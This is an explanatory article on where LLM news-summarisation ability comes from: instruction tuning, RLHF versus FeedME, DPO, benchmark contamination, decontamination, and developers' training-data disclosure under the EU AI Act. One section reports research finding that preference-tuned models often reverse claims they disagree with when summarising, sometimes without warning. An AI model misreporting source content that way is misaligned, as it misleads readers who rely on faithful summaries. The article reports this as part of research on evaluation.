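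By the last step, reinforcement learning, the model can usually write several acceptable two-sentence summaries. Training against the reward model makes it more likely to produce the ones that labellers would probably rank higher. This step can improve how well the model follows instructions about length and focus only as far as the reward model's scores reflect whether a summary follows them.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, lowered the model's scores on some public benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text in with the customer prompts. If that text included benchmark stories, the model could have been trained on them again at this stage.

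### What the user prompts achieved

In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given examples in the prompt. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summarisation, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT also obeyed explicit limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3, though it still had trouble writing a summary in a set number of sentences. It could summarise computer code, even though code was very rare in its fine-tuning data. These results cover mixed tasks and compare the finished model with GPT-3, so they don't show how much its news summaries improved or which training step was responsible.

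The same paper compares the two kinds of data directly. The researchers fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 model on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, from T0's mixture. On customer prompts, both models did about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and slightly worse than the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the academic datasets' focus on easily scored tasks such as classification, while about 57% of customer prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The test favoured the demonstrations because they came from the same source as the test prompts. Only about 4% of those prompts asked for summaries, so the results don't show which data would be better for summarising news.

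*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a similar experiment with newer data. The researchers trained models on a base mix of 100,000 examples combined with different datasets. They scored the models on several tests, including AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. Adding FLAN's academic tasks again did little for open-ended requests, leaving the AlpacaEval score at 5.8, though it raised a reasoning score from 29.5 to 35.0. Adding WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the AlpacaEval score to 19.2.

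### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

When T0 and InstructGPT summarise the same Daily Mail test article from the same instruction, with no examples in the prompt, both results count as zero-shot. But T0 was trained on other Daily Mail stories and their bullet-point summaries, so for T0 "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contained no examples.

A model trained on user prompts may not have seen any examples from the benchmark. It then has to rely on the instruction and on a general idea of what people want from a summary. A customer could have pasted a benchmark article into the Playground, but that would be much less systematic than training on the benchmark's training split.

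The difference affects automatic scores most. Retkowski notes that in Goyal and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned GPT-3 scored below T0 on automatic metrics, yet human raters clearly preferred its summaries. Task exposure would produce this pattern, since it can raise ROUGE scores without improving the summaries. Ranking the two models by ROUGE in one "zero-shot" column therefore compares a model trained for the benchmark with one that perhaps was not. The scores would be more informative if evaluators recorded beside each one whether the developer is known to have trained on the benchmark's training split.

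### Summarisation data in open recipes of 2025 and 2026

Most developers say too little about their data for an evaluator to fill in that column. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, was a response to this, and Olmo 3 reuses much of its data. The recipe's stages are supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that in the last stage a fixed rule, such as a check on a mathematical answer, replaces the reward model.

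Two fully open projects report separate figures for summarisation. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) covers a set of Portuguese-language models, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers a multilingual family from Switzerland.

| Model | Training stage | Relevant data | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct | supervised | FLAN, all tasks | 89,981 of 2,152,112 prompts (4.2%) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | DPO | FLAN, all tasks | 16,120 of 259,922 prompts (6.2%) |
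| Tucano 2 Instruct | supervised | summarisation | about 290,000 of 874 million tokens (0.03%) |
| Apertus 1.5 | supervised | summarisation, from the SmolTalk2 collection | 92,728 examples |

FLAN's 4.2% share of Olmo 3's supervised prompts matches InstructGPT's summarisation share only by coincidence. FLAN covers many tasks, so its summarisation prompts make up less than 4.2% of the total, but *Olmo 3* gives FLAN a single line in its table of sources and doesn't state the exact share. Another 302,406 of the supervised prompts (14%) come from WildChat, and some of those users probably asked for summaries too. Olmo 3 Instruct was therefore trained on both task datasets and user requests, and neither meaning of "zero-shot" fits it neatly. If its FLAN sample includes CNN/DailyMail or XSum pairs, the model has had some task exposure, but far less than T0.

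At 500 tokens per example, the labelled summarisation data in Tucano 2 would amount to only about 600 examples. There may be more in the "general instruction following" category, which makes up 80% of the tokens. The Apertus figure is much larger, but readers can't tell from it how many of the texts are news stories or whether any come from a benchmark. The size of a summarisation set doesn't measure task exposure unless someone has checked where its articles and summaries came from.

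Models now do much of the work that InstructGPT's labellers did. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 replaced older models' answers in the supervised data with answers from GPT-4.1. To make many of the preference pairs, the researchers gave the same prompt to 32B and 0.6B Qwen3 models and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in other pairs. Both methods favoured longer answers, so the team limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. The list of sources puts FLAN under another heading, so the limit may not apply to its summarisation prompts.

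Reinforcement learning now also trains models to follow constraints that a program can check, which matters for requests like the one about the minister. Length is the easiest part of summarisation to check this way, since a program can count sentences and reward a model for writing exactly two. About 22% of Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning prompts carry constraints of this kind. On IFBench, which tests kinds of constraint that the developers had held back, the 7B model's score rose from 27.4 after supervised training to 29.3 after DPO and 32.3 after reinforcement learning. For general chat, where no rule can tell a good answer from a bad one, the developers used another language model as the judge.

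Ai2's newer releases serve other purposes. In late November 2026, it published Olmicro, five small models for studying how abilities develop during training. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, which Ai2 published on 1 December, describes an agent that searches for information and writes reports.

### Instruction data before instruction tuning

Open recipes also show that a current base model may already have been trained to follow instructions. Before Olmo 3's supervised stage, Ai2 ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text, including part of FLAN and the supervised data from Tülu 3. Ai2 included FLAN because it had improved question answering in small trials. Later, while training the model to handle longer texts, Ai2 added synthetic exercises built from scientific papers. One of the twelve formats was a short summary of the information about a given term in extracts from the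 paper.

Apertus 1.5 had a similar mixture, with 1.2% of the text-only data in the last of its three main stages of continued pretraining coming from the set intended for supervised fine-tuning. Comparing these base models with their instruction-tuned versions will therefore miss whatever the base models had already learned from such data.

*Represented but misread* (2026) lists public versions of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 from after each stage of instruction tuning. Olmo 3 also has a line of models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no supervised stage. An evaluator can give the same article to each version and see at which stage the summaries change.

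### What decontamination removes

Decontamination is the removal of training items that match benchmark items. For all three instruction-tuning stages of Olmo 3, Ai2 looked for shared sequences of eight tokens and removed training data that contained at least half of a test item's sequences. But it compared the data only with the benchmarks it planned to use. Its evaluation suite for the instruction-tuned models covers mathematics, coding, knowledge and chat, and has no summarisation benchmark. The filter therefore did not check for test articles from CNN/DailyMail or XSum.

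Adding those benchmarks to the list would not be enough. An average XSum item has a 431-word article and a 23-word reference. Treated as one text, with words as tokens, it contains 447 eight-word sequences. A training document that contained the reference sentence but not the article would match only 16 of them, less than 4%, so the complete right answer would stay in the data. The filter for Olmo 3's midtraining stage had a related problem with a reading test that asks short questions about long passages. The researchers solved it by matching questions, answers and passages separately, with most weight on the question. A summarisation item has no distinctive question, so a filter for news benchmarks would have to look for the article and the reference separately.

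Newer filters can catch reworded text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on a family of models from NVIDIA, describes one that looks for shared word sequences and compares meaning numerically, then uses Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the closest matches. It checks only the user's side of each supervised example, so in a summarisation example it checks the article but not the summary, which is in the reply.

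For Apertus 1.5, decontamination removed 16 of the SmolTalk2 summarisation examples. This low number is reassuring only about the benchmarks the developers checked. When the training data is open, an evaluator can check other benchmarks by searching the data for the test articles and, separately, for their reference summaries.

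## Working out which training stage produced the ability

Much of the evidence that instruction tuning makes models good at summarising news comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had people rate summaries by ten models. The ratings suggest that much of the skill was there before tuning, because a few examples in the prompt gave untuned models most of the benefit of tuning. The researchers inferred from the models' names that OpenAI had trained its tuned models with reinforcement learning, but OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning for the largest one.

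### Ten models, with and without examples

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on 100 articles from the validation split of each benchmark. Six were OpenAI's GPT-3 models in three sizes (ada, curie and davinci), with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. Of the other four, from Meta, Tsinghua University, Cohere and Anthropic, only Anthropic's was instruction-tuned. All ten models wrote summaries with five examples in the prompt, but only the OpenAI models were also tested zero-shot, because computing resources and access were limited. Three crowd workers from a pool of 30 independently rated each summary. The table gives average coherence ratings on CNN/DailyMail, on a scale of 1 to 5.

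| Size | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, five examples | Tuned, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M (ada) | 1.92 | 4.02 | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| 6.7B (curie) | 1.77 | 4.24 | 3.87 | 4.30 |
| 175B (davinci) | 2.65 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 4.13 |

The smallest instruction-tuned model scored 4.02 and a base model with 500 times as many parameters scored 2.65 when both were given only an instruction. The base model often ignored the instruction and wrote something irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, not size, is the key to zero-shot summarisation.

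Five examples raised the 175B base model's score from 2.65 to 3.95, closing 87% of the 1.50-point gap between it and the tuned model in the zero-shot test. They closed 85% of the gap for the 6.7B model and 86% for the 350M model. For relevance, the examples closed between 76% and 84% of the gap.

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, and these were short, with articles of 50 to 150 tokens. Nobody could learn from five such examples how to find the main point of a news story or keep track of the people in it. The examples can show that the text after each article is a summary, roughly how long it is and where it stops. So the base model probably already had most of the ability to summarise, and the instruction alone had failed to elicit it.

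If the base model's pretraining data included CNN and Daily Mail pages, examples in the same format could instead have prompted it to recite the pages' bullet points, which are the benchmark's reference summaries. But raters gave those summaries only 3.20 for coherence, so a model that mostly recited them should have scored well below the base model's 3.95. The model may still have learned to summarise from thousands of other news pages with bullet points. Prompting a base model with examples can show that the ability predates instruction tuning, but not whether it came from text like the benchmark's.

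Instruction tuning is also a weaker predictor of summary quality when the prompt includes five examples. Anthropic's tuned 52B model scored 3.88 for coherence, slightly below the 175B GPT-3 base model, although the two models differ in many ways besides tuning.

On XSum, the examples raised the 175B base model's coherence from 2.78 to 4.69, higher than the tuned model's 4.41 without examples. They also lowered the base model's faithfulness from 0.80 to 0.69 and the tuned model's from 0.97 to 0.77. XSum's reference summaries often contain claims that the article doesn't support, and both models seem to have imitated this. It is not known whether a base model could reach a faithfulness of 0.97 with better examples.

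GPT-2 had provided a weaker hint of the same thing in 2019. OpenAI's researchers put "TL;DR:" after CNN/DailyMail articles and took the first three sentences the base model wrote as the summary. Without the cue, its average ROUGE score fell by 6.4 points, so the cue prompted behaviour that no one had trained separately. But the summaries were poor, and barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

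### How little has to be added

The idea that tuning mostly brings out what pretraining has taught is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Its original wording, from 2023, left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so its supporters and critics often argued about different things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those words with a length:

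C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Here T is a task, δ is a target score and θ is a model's weights. P is a program that may use those weights, and len(P) is its length in bits. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. Nobody can compute this minimum, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on it. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights.

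Zhang and colleagues' five-example prompt can serve as such a program. It contains five articles of at most 150 tokens, each with a summary of about 56 tokens, for a total of roughly 1,000 tokens, or 4 kilobytes of text. With this prompt, the GPT-3 base model scored 3.95 for coherence. By comparison, all of CNN/DailyMail's training pairs would take up nearly a gigabyte. Elicitation is a matter of degree on this measure, because the less one has to add to reach a given score, the more of the ability the model already had.

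Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the measure to randomly initialised, pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 7B. Strong scores first became possible after pretraining, but the programs needed to get the best scores from the pretrained models were typically megabytes to gigabytes in size. After instruction tuning, far shorter programs reached the same scores. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the results support the general picture but do not establish that it holds for summarisation.

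Tuning may also teach something. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compares tuned models with base models that received only the superficial part of the tuning, and finds that this part doesn't account for all of tuning's effect in tests that include mathematics, safety and truthfulness. In Zhang and colleagues' ratings, the 6.7B base model still scored 0.43 points below its tuned counterpart when it was given examples. That gap could reflect a skill taught by tuning, or it could be because the examples were mediocre.

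### Three explanations for the gain

Zhang and colleagues suggest three reasons instruction tuning helped. The tuning data may have contained better summaries than the benchmarks do. Learning from people's preferences may work better than imitating written summaries, partly because people don't always prefer the kind of summary they write themselves. Or training on many different tasks may improve summarising. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the tuned models differed from the base models in all three respects. Separating them would take new training runs from a single base model.

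| Explanation | Training runs to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better summaries | supervised fine-tuning on the benchmark's references, and on careful summaries of the same articles | the careful summaries close most of the gap |
| Learning from preferences | imitating the best of a set of rated summaries, and training on the full ratings of the same set | the full ratings give better summaries at equal length |
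| Practice on many tasks | an instruction mixture with its summarisation examples removed, and the complete mixture | summaries improve almost as much without the examples |

The explanations can all be partly true, so it would be better to vary the three factors in combination. For instance, training on better summaries might help a model only if it is also trained on other tasks.

Karouzos's team got a large gain with Llama from a stronger model's summaries, without preference training, which favours the table's "better summaries" explanation. The 2020 Reddit experiment didn't compare preference training with training on equally careful demonstrations. Only a small share of InstructGPT's prompts were for summarisation, so the ability plausibly transferred from other tasks, but nobody tested this by removing those prompts.

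### What OpenAI had done

Zhang and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper for all three tuned OpenAI models, but they warn in a footnote that they inferred the training details from the models' names and that the actual details may differ. The names suggested reinforcement learning, because Ouyang and colleagues use "InstructGPT" by default for models trained with PPO and some pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the largest tuned model's success "might be credited to" learning from human feedback.

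In a side note to its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI said that the versions it offered customers used a "similar but slightly different" method. It gave the details in late November 2022, in a web page called the model index for researchers. According to the index, OpenAI had made text-davinci-002, the largest tuned model in the comparison, by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI called this method FeedME, for "feedback made easy". It involved no reinforcement learning, but OpenAI trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO.

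By March 2023, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) had repeated the description. The journal version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, revised that July and published in January 2024, still called the training details unknown. For most of 2022, other researchers commonly attributed the quirks of text-davinci-002 to RLHF.

The index listed FeedME for text-curie-001, the tuned 6.7B model, but had no entry for text-ada-001, the smallest. In a question on OpenAI's forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a user points out that the ada base model was also missing from the index's table of research models. Another user replies that ada has about 350M parameters, an estimate based on its test scores matching those of a GPT-3 model of that size. The most striking score in the comparison is the 350M model's 4.02, but OpenAI's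 index didn't give that model's training method, and its size is an outside estimate.

The two 175B models also differ in their base model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis* explains that OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text. The rise from 2.65 to 4.15 therefore includes the effect of that difference. The 6.7B pair is the best documented of the three and, judging by the names, both models start from curie. It also shows the largest zero-shot gain, from 1.77 to 4.24. Zhang and colleagues' main conclusion, that instruction tuning greatly improved zero-shot summaries, still holds. But reinforcement learning can't have been necessary, since supervised fine-tuning produced the two best tuned models.

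### Is imitating top-rated answers learning from feedback?

Suppose a labeller rates four summaries of an article 7, 7, 6 and 2. FeedME trains the model to reproduce the two rated 7 and discards the others, so it treats the 6 and the 2 the same. A reward model could learn from the five pairs with different ratings, and would learn what to avoid from the summary rated 2.

The two methods are closer mathematically than they look. Let r be 1 for a summary rated 7 and 0 for any other. Imitating the top-rated summaries changes the parameters in the direction

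r × ∇ log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to summary y of article x, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that raises it fastest. The simplest form of reinforcement learning makes the same update, provided that the model being trained wrote the summaries. With FeedME, the summaries stay fixed while the model changes. In PPO, the model keeps writing new ones, and the reward model scores them, so training can reach summaries that no labeller has seen.

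FeedME uses human ratings to select training examples, so it is learning from human feedback in a broad sense, but it isn't RLHF. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could still have picked up its effects by imitation.

Comparing text-davinci-002 (trained with FeedME) with text-davinci-003 (trained with PPO) might suggest what PPO adds. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) gave both models 100 BBC articles with specific requests, such as a timeline of one company's history. Crowd workers ranked the summaries, and the researchers converted the ranks to scores out of 5. The PPO model scored 3.24 overall and the FeedME model 2.34. There were no factual errors in 71%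 of the PPO model's summaries and 64% of the FeedME model's.

Differences in summary length complicate this comparison. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports that text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more than text-davinci-002 when asked to summarise the introductions of 60 Wikipedia articles. Its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, against 23 for the older model. Scale had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's wordiness. In Liu and Fabbri's study, the PPO model's biggest advantage was that it left out less of the important information (3.70 against 2.60), and raters' overall rankings agreed more closely with their rankings for missing information than with those for irrelevant information. A longer summary would therefore have an advantage in both the missing-information and overall rankings. OpenAI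 may also have changed the training data between the two models, so the 0.9-point difference can't be credited to PPO alone.

*SuperHF* (2023) describes a more controlled version of the test. The researchers imitated FeedME by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on the preferred answers from 49,516 comparisons, then applied RLHF to the result. RLHF raised the reward model's scores only marginally. Imitation may already have captured most of the benefit, but RLHF didn't raise the scores when applied directly to LLaMA either, so the reinforcement learning may have worked badly.

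### Small models that gained little

Instruction tuning doesn't always help as much as it helped GPT-3. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* covers 19 general-purpose models with under 4 billion parameters, including five pairs of base and tuned models. Each model received 2,000 articles and the request "Summarize the news in two sentences." The researchers used BERTScore to compare the summaries with those of two 70B-class models, and an error detector to find the percentage that were consistent with the article.

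| Model | BERTScore, base → tuned | Factually consistent, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.2 → 72.2 | 94.2% → 92.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.3 → 74.4 | 95.2% → 94.7% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 68.9 → 68.4 | 94.5% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 71.4 → 71.4 | 96.5% → 92.5% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 67.8 → 67.9 | 92.5% → 89.5% |

The two Llama models gained 10 to 12 points, and the other three barely changed. Consistency fell in all five pairs. The results were similar on the 500 articles the researchers collected from the BBC's website for January to March 2024, where the larger Llama model gained about 8 points and Qwen2 1.5B lost a fraction of a point. Six people rated summaries of 20 of these articles for relevance. They gave the larger Llama base model 2.08 out of 5 and its tuned version 4.23.

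Part of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues comes from how the researchers collected the outputs. They stopped each model at its first line break and removed incomplete sentences. The irrelevant question in the GPT-3 base model's summary of the handbag story came on a new line, so this procedure would have deleted it. The small base models therefore had help with stopping at the right point, which is one of the things instruction tuning teaches. BERTScore is also a less direct measure of coherence than the ratings Zhang and colleagues collected.

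The base models may also have differed. Qwen2 and InternLM2 could have learned to follow instructions during pretraining, as Olmo 3 probably did from its midtraining data, which would have left little for the later stage to improve. GPT-3 is less likely to have learned this way because it dates from 2020, before developers commonly put instruction data into pretraining.

### Comparing checkpoints of one model

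Nobody can repeat the original comparison, because OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 base models and their tuned versions on 4 January 2024. Open model families allow a better test, because evaluators can compare their checkpoints, the copies of a model saved after each training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the full sequence of checkpoints, from base model to final version, for OLMo 2 in four sizes from 1B to 32B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. For Tülu 3 8B, it lists the checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning onwards. All these models went through direct preference optimisation (DPO) before reinforcement learning. According to *Represented but misread*, Apertus 1.5 went through them in the reverse order, so evaluators can check whether an effect comes from DPO or from whichever stage comes second after the base model.

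Nobody appears to have published the full comparison on fresh news articles, with and without examples in the prompt and with summaries of equal length. Two studies cover parts of it. *GVPO* (2025) reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that summarised Reddit posts. Its summaries beat human-written ones 42% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 68% after DPO. But the same reward model scored the DPO training data and judged the summaries, so some of the increase may only reflect a closer fit to that model's scoring.

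The other study followed one kind of error through the stages. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents that present a claim as the finding of a large study. The documents in each pair differ only in their claim, with one making a claim the model accepts and the other contradicting it. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, though it may add a separate disclaimer. The researchers measured the gap between the percentage of faithful summaries for documents the model agrees with and the percentage for those it disagrees with. A model that faithfully reports 98% of the claims it accepts and 72% of those it rejects has a gap of 26 points.

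| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

Reinforcement learning then reduced the gap to 23.2 points for the 8B Tülu model and left it at 31.4 for the 70B one. The kind of error changed too. On documents about safety and social bias, the 70B model reversed the claim without any warning in 6% of summaries after supervised fine-tuning and in 47% after DPO. Zahraei and colleagues think the cause is preference data in which annotators or models had rejected faithful summaries of harmful claims. When they ran the training without the safety data, supervised fine-tuning added 8.7 points to the gap and DPO another 11.5, so safety data can't be the whole explanation.

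These documents were constructed, and a language model judged the summaries. Still, news stories often report false claims, and a summary that corrects a minister's statement without saying so misreports the story. Ratings of coherence and relevance would not reflect this error, so the test articles should include some disputed claims.

To run the comparison on news, an evaluator needs articles published after every checkpoint's training cutoff. This is true even though the checkpoints share a base model, because each later stage adds data that may include benchmark summaries. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 articles and about 5 with 400.

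Each checkpoint should summarise every article twice, once from an instruction alone and once after a few well-written examples. Unlike base models, tuned models are usually trained with special markers around the user's message, so the tuned checkpoints should also be given the prompt without markers. Raters should judge the complete outputs and, separately, versions cut at the end of the summary. If a base model's ratings improve greatly once its output is cut, its main problem was failing to stop when the summary was finished.

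Asking every checkpoint for 50 words doesn't guarantee summaries of equal length, since a model may ignore the limit. The evaluator can instead have each checkpoint write several summaries and keep the one closest to 50 words. Because length is part of what the training changed, the evaluator can then repeat the analysis on the first summary each checkpoint wrote.

| Pattern in the ratings | Likely reading |
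|---|---|
| The base model is poor zero-shot but close to the tuned ones with examples | pretraining supplied the skill, and tuning made an instruction enough to elicit it |
| The base model is poor in both tests, and scores jump after supervised fine-tuning | supervised fine-tuning taught something, unless the examples were bad |
| Scores jump after DPO and stay up at equal length | preference training improved the content |
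| Scores jump after DPO but not at equal length | preference training mainly made the summaries longer |
| The base model is already good zero-shot | instruction data probably entered during pretraining |

One line of Olmo 3 models is trained without a separate supervised stage. If one of those models summarises well zero-shot, it didn't need that stage to learn to respond to a request for a summary.

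Even a clean result would provide little evidence about human feedback of the kind used to train InstructGPT. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same three stages as Tülu 3, and neither recipe trains against a reward model fitted to thousands of human comparisons. To measure what human judgements add, an evaluator would have to train two more versions from the same supervised checkpoint, one on human preferences between summaries and one on a model's preferences between the same summaries.

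## Finding out what was in the training data, and why developers withhold it

Only a few open models have public checkpoints from every training stage. For other models, evaluators have to rely on what developers publish about the training data, and developers seldom mention news benchmarks. Published documents can sometimes confirm that a developer used XSum or CNN/DailyMail, but ruling it out requires searching the data itself.

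### Where to look

The technical report is the first place to look because it may list the datasets used at each training stage. The Olmo 3 report, for example, gives the number of prompts from FLAN, a mixture that includes both news benchmarks, so an evaluator has reason to suspect task exposure. A decontamination section, if there is one, may show which benchmarks the developer checked. A model may have been trained on XSum even if its report doesn't mention it, because developers need not name every dataset. Some omit the subject altogether. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of how it had built the dataset. Ordinary web pages are also worth checking, since OpenAI used one to disclose how it had trained text-davinci-002.

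A system card accompanies a new model and deals mainly with safety testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has short sections on training data and crowd workers. But readers can't tell from a phrase like "proprietary mix" whether a model was trained on XSum. Evaluators should save a dated copy, because developers revise these documents. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed it six days later.

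A model card is a short description of a model. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, the card may link to the training data, and a link to XSum's training split would establish task exposure. But only 44.2% of models there had a card, according to an earlier analysis cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Cards for closed models may contain very little about data, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* points out for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

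The statutory summary, a form that EU law requires for general-purpose models, can be hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a group at Trinity College Dublin, reports that OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the models' documentation. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, links to all the summaries it has found. A summary is unlikely to name a small dataset, but it gives the latest date of data collection. For GPT-6 Astra, this was 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, and for Claude Opus 5 it was July 2026, the month of release. Articles for a fresh test have to be newer than the date given for the model being tested.

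When a developer publishes the training data, an evaluator can search it for XSum's 11,334 test articles and their one-sentence reference summaries to find out whether the model was trained on them.

### Two closed models and an open one

The table compares four kinds of training data. The entries for the closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The open model is Olmo 3 Instruct, whose training data Ai2 has published.

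| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawl, partners' data; no websites named | Common Crawl, Anthropic's own crawl, licensed data; no websites named | corpus available to search |
| Demonstrations | general description of data made by people and models | synthetic data mentioned, but no separate account of demonstrations | 2,152,112 supervised prompts, with sources |
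| Preference data | not mentioned | mentioned, without sources or amounts | 259,922 prompts, with sources |
| User data | may include ChatGPT and Codex conversations | conversations from users who allow it or send feedback | 302,406 of the supervised prompts, from the public WildChat collection |

Neither company mentions news in its summary, although the EU's form suggests "news" as a type of website to list. The models may still have trained on a lot of news, since Common Crawl includes news sites. Anthropic also used datasets from "platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace" but doesn't name them. Hugging Face hosts copies of both news benchmarks, so the unnamed datasets may or may not include them.

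OpenAI says it worked with "experienced professionals" on demonstrations of knowledge work, and that specialised models may have generated demonstrations of instruction following. Either set could include summarising documents, but OpenAI doesn't list the tasks.

Preference data is the least disclosed of the four. Anthropic lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text. The form has a later field for human feedback and other sources, where Anthropic mentions only "acquired physical texts". Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that reviewers judge several responses to a prompt on criteria such as quality and accuracy. None of this shows whether the reviewers judged summaries of news articles. If either company had trained on the CNN/DailyMail ratings from OpenAI's 2020 experiment, an evaluator could not detect this preference overlap from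 the company's training-data summary.

User data is a less obvious way for benchmark articles to enter the training data. If someone pastes a benchmark article into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, OpenAI may train on both, depending on the user's settings. Anthropic also uses data from its employees' work with internal models. Neither company says how much user data it used.

According to the AI Accountability Lab, Google publishes a single training-data summary for a broad family of models, even when their training differed significantly. An evaluator who tests one Gemini model can't tell which parts of the summary apply to it.

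### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of a general-purpose model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the required detail depends on the source of the data.

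| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | names of the "large" ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | whether there are licences, and whether they cover text, images or other media |
| Other private datasets | names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data from the developer's own crawling | the crawler, the period, the types of content, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content |
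| User data | whether the developer used it, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Human labels and feedback | a description in prose |

A public text dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public text datasets used in training. XSum contains 226,711 articles of about 454 words each, including the reference summary, which comes to about 103 million words, or roughly 135 million tokens. If a developer trained on a trillion tokens of public text datasets, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens, more than 200 times the size of XSum, so the developer could train on the whole benchmark, including the test split, without having to name it.

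The list of domains wouldn't answer the question either. If it included bbc.co.uk, the evaluator would learn that the developer trained on BBC pages, but not whether they included the story of the plane on the beach or whether the story still had its opening sentence. Even a range of publication dates couldn't separate XSum's test articles from its training articles, because the dataset was split at random, with only one article in twenty going to the test split. If bbc.co.uk were missing from the list, the story could still be in the training data. The list covers only the developer's own crawling, so it leaves out BBC pages in Common Crawl, and other websites may have copied the story.

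Collection dates could be more useful for CNN/DailyMail, because its test articles are all from April 2015 and data collected before then could not include them. But OpenAI gives the period for its crawled data as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026", which includes that month. The period starts more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so someone else probably collected some of the data. Anthropic began crawling only in March 2024, but it could still have collected the test articles, because old news stories often stay online for years.

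Developers disclose less than the template asks for. The AI Accountability Lab reported in August 2026 that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl or similar well-known datasets but didn't specify the version. Common Crawl publishes a new version every few weeks or months. An evaluator who knew which versions a developer used could check them for a particular BBC page, but still couldn't tell whether the developer had filtered it out.

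The Commission encourages developers to tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they trained on content from a particular domain. An evaluator could make such a request, since the Commission lists scientific research among the interests that the summaries serve. But developers don't have to answer, and any answer would again cover only the domain as a whole.

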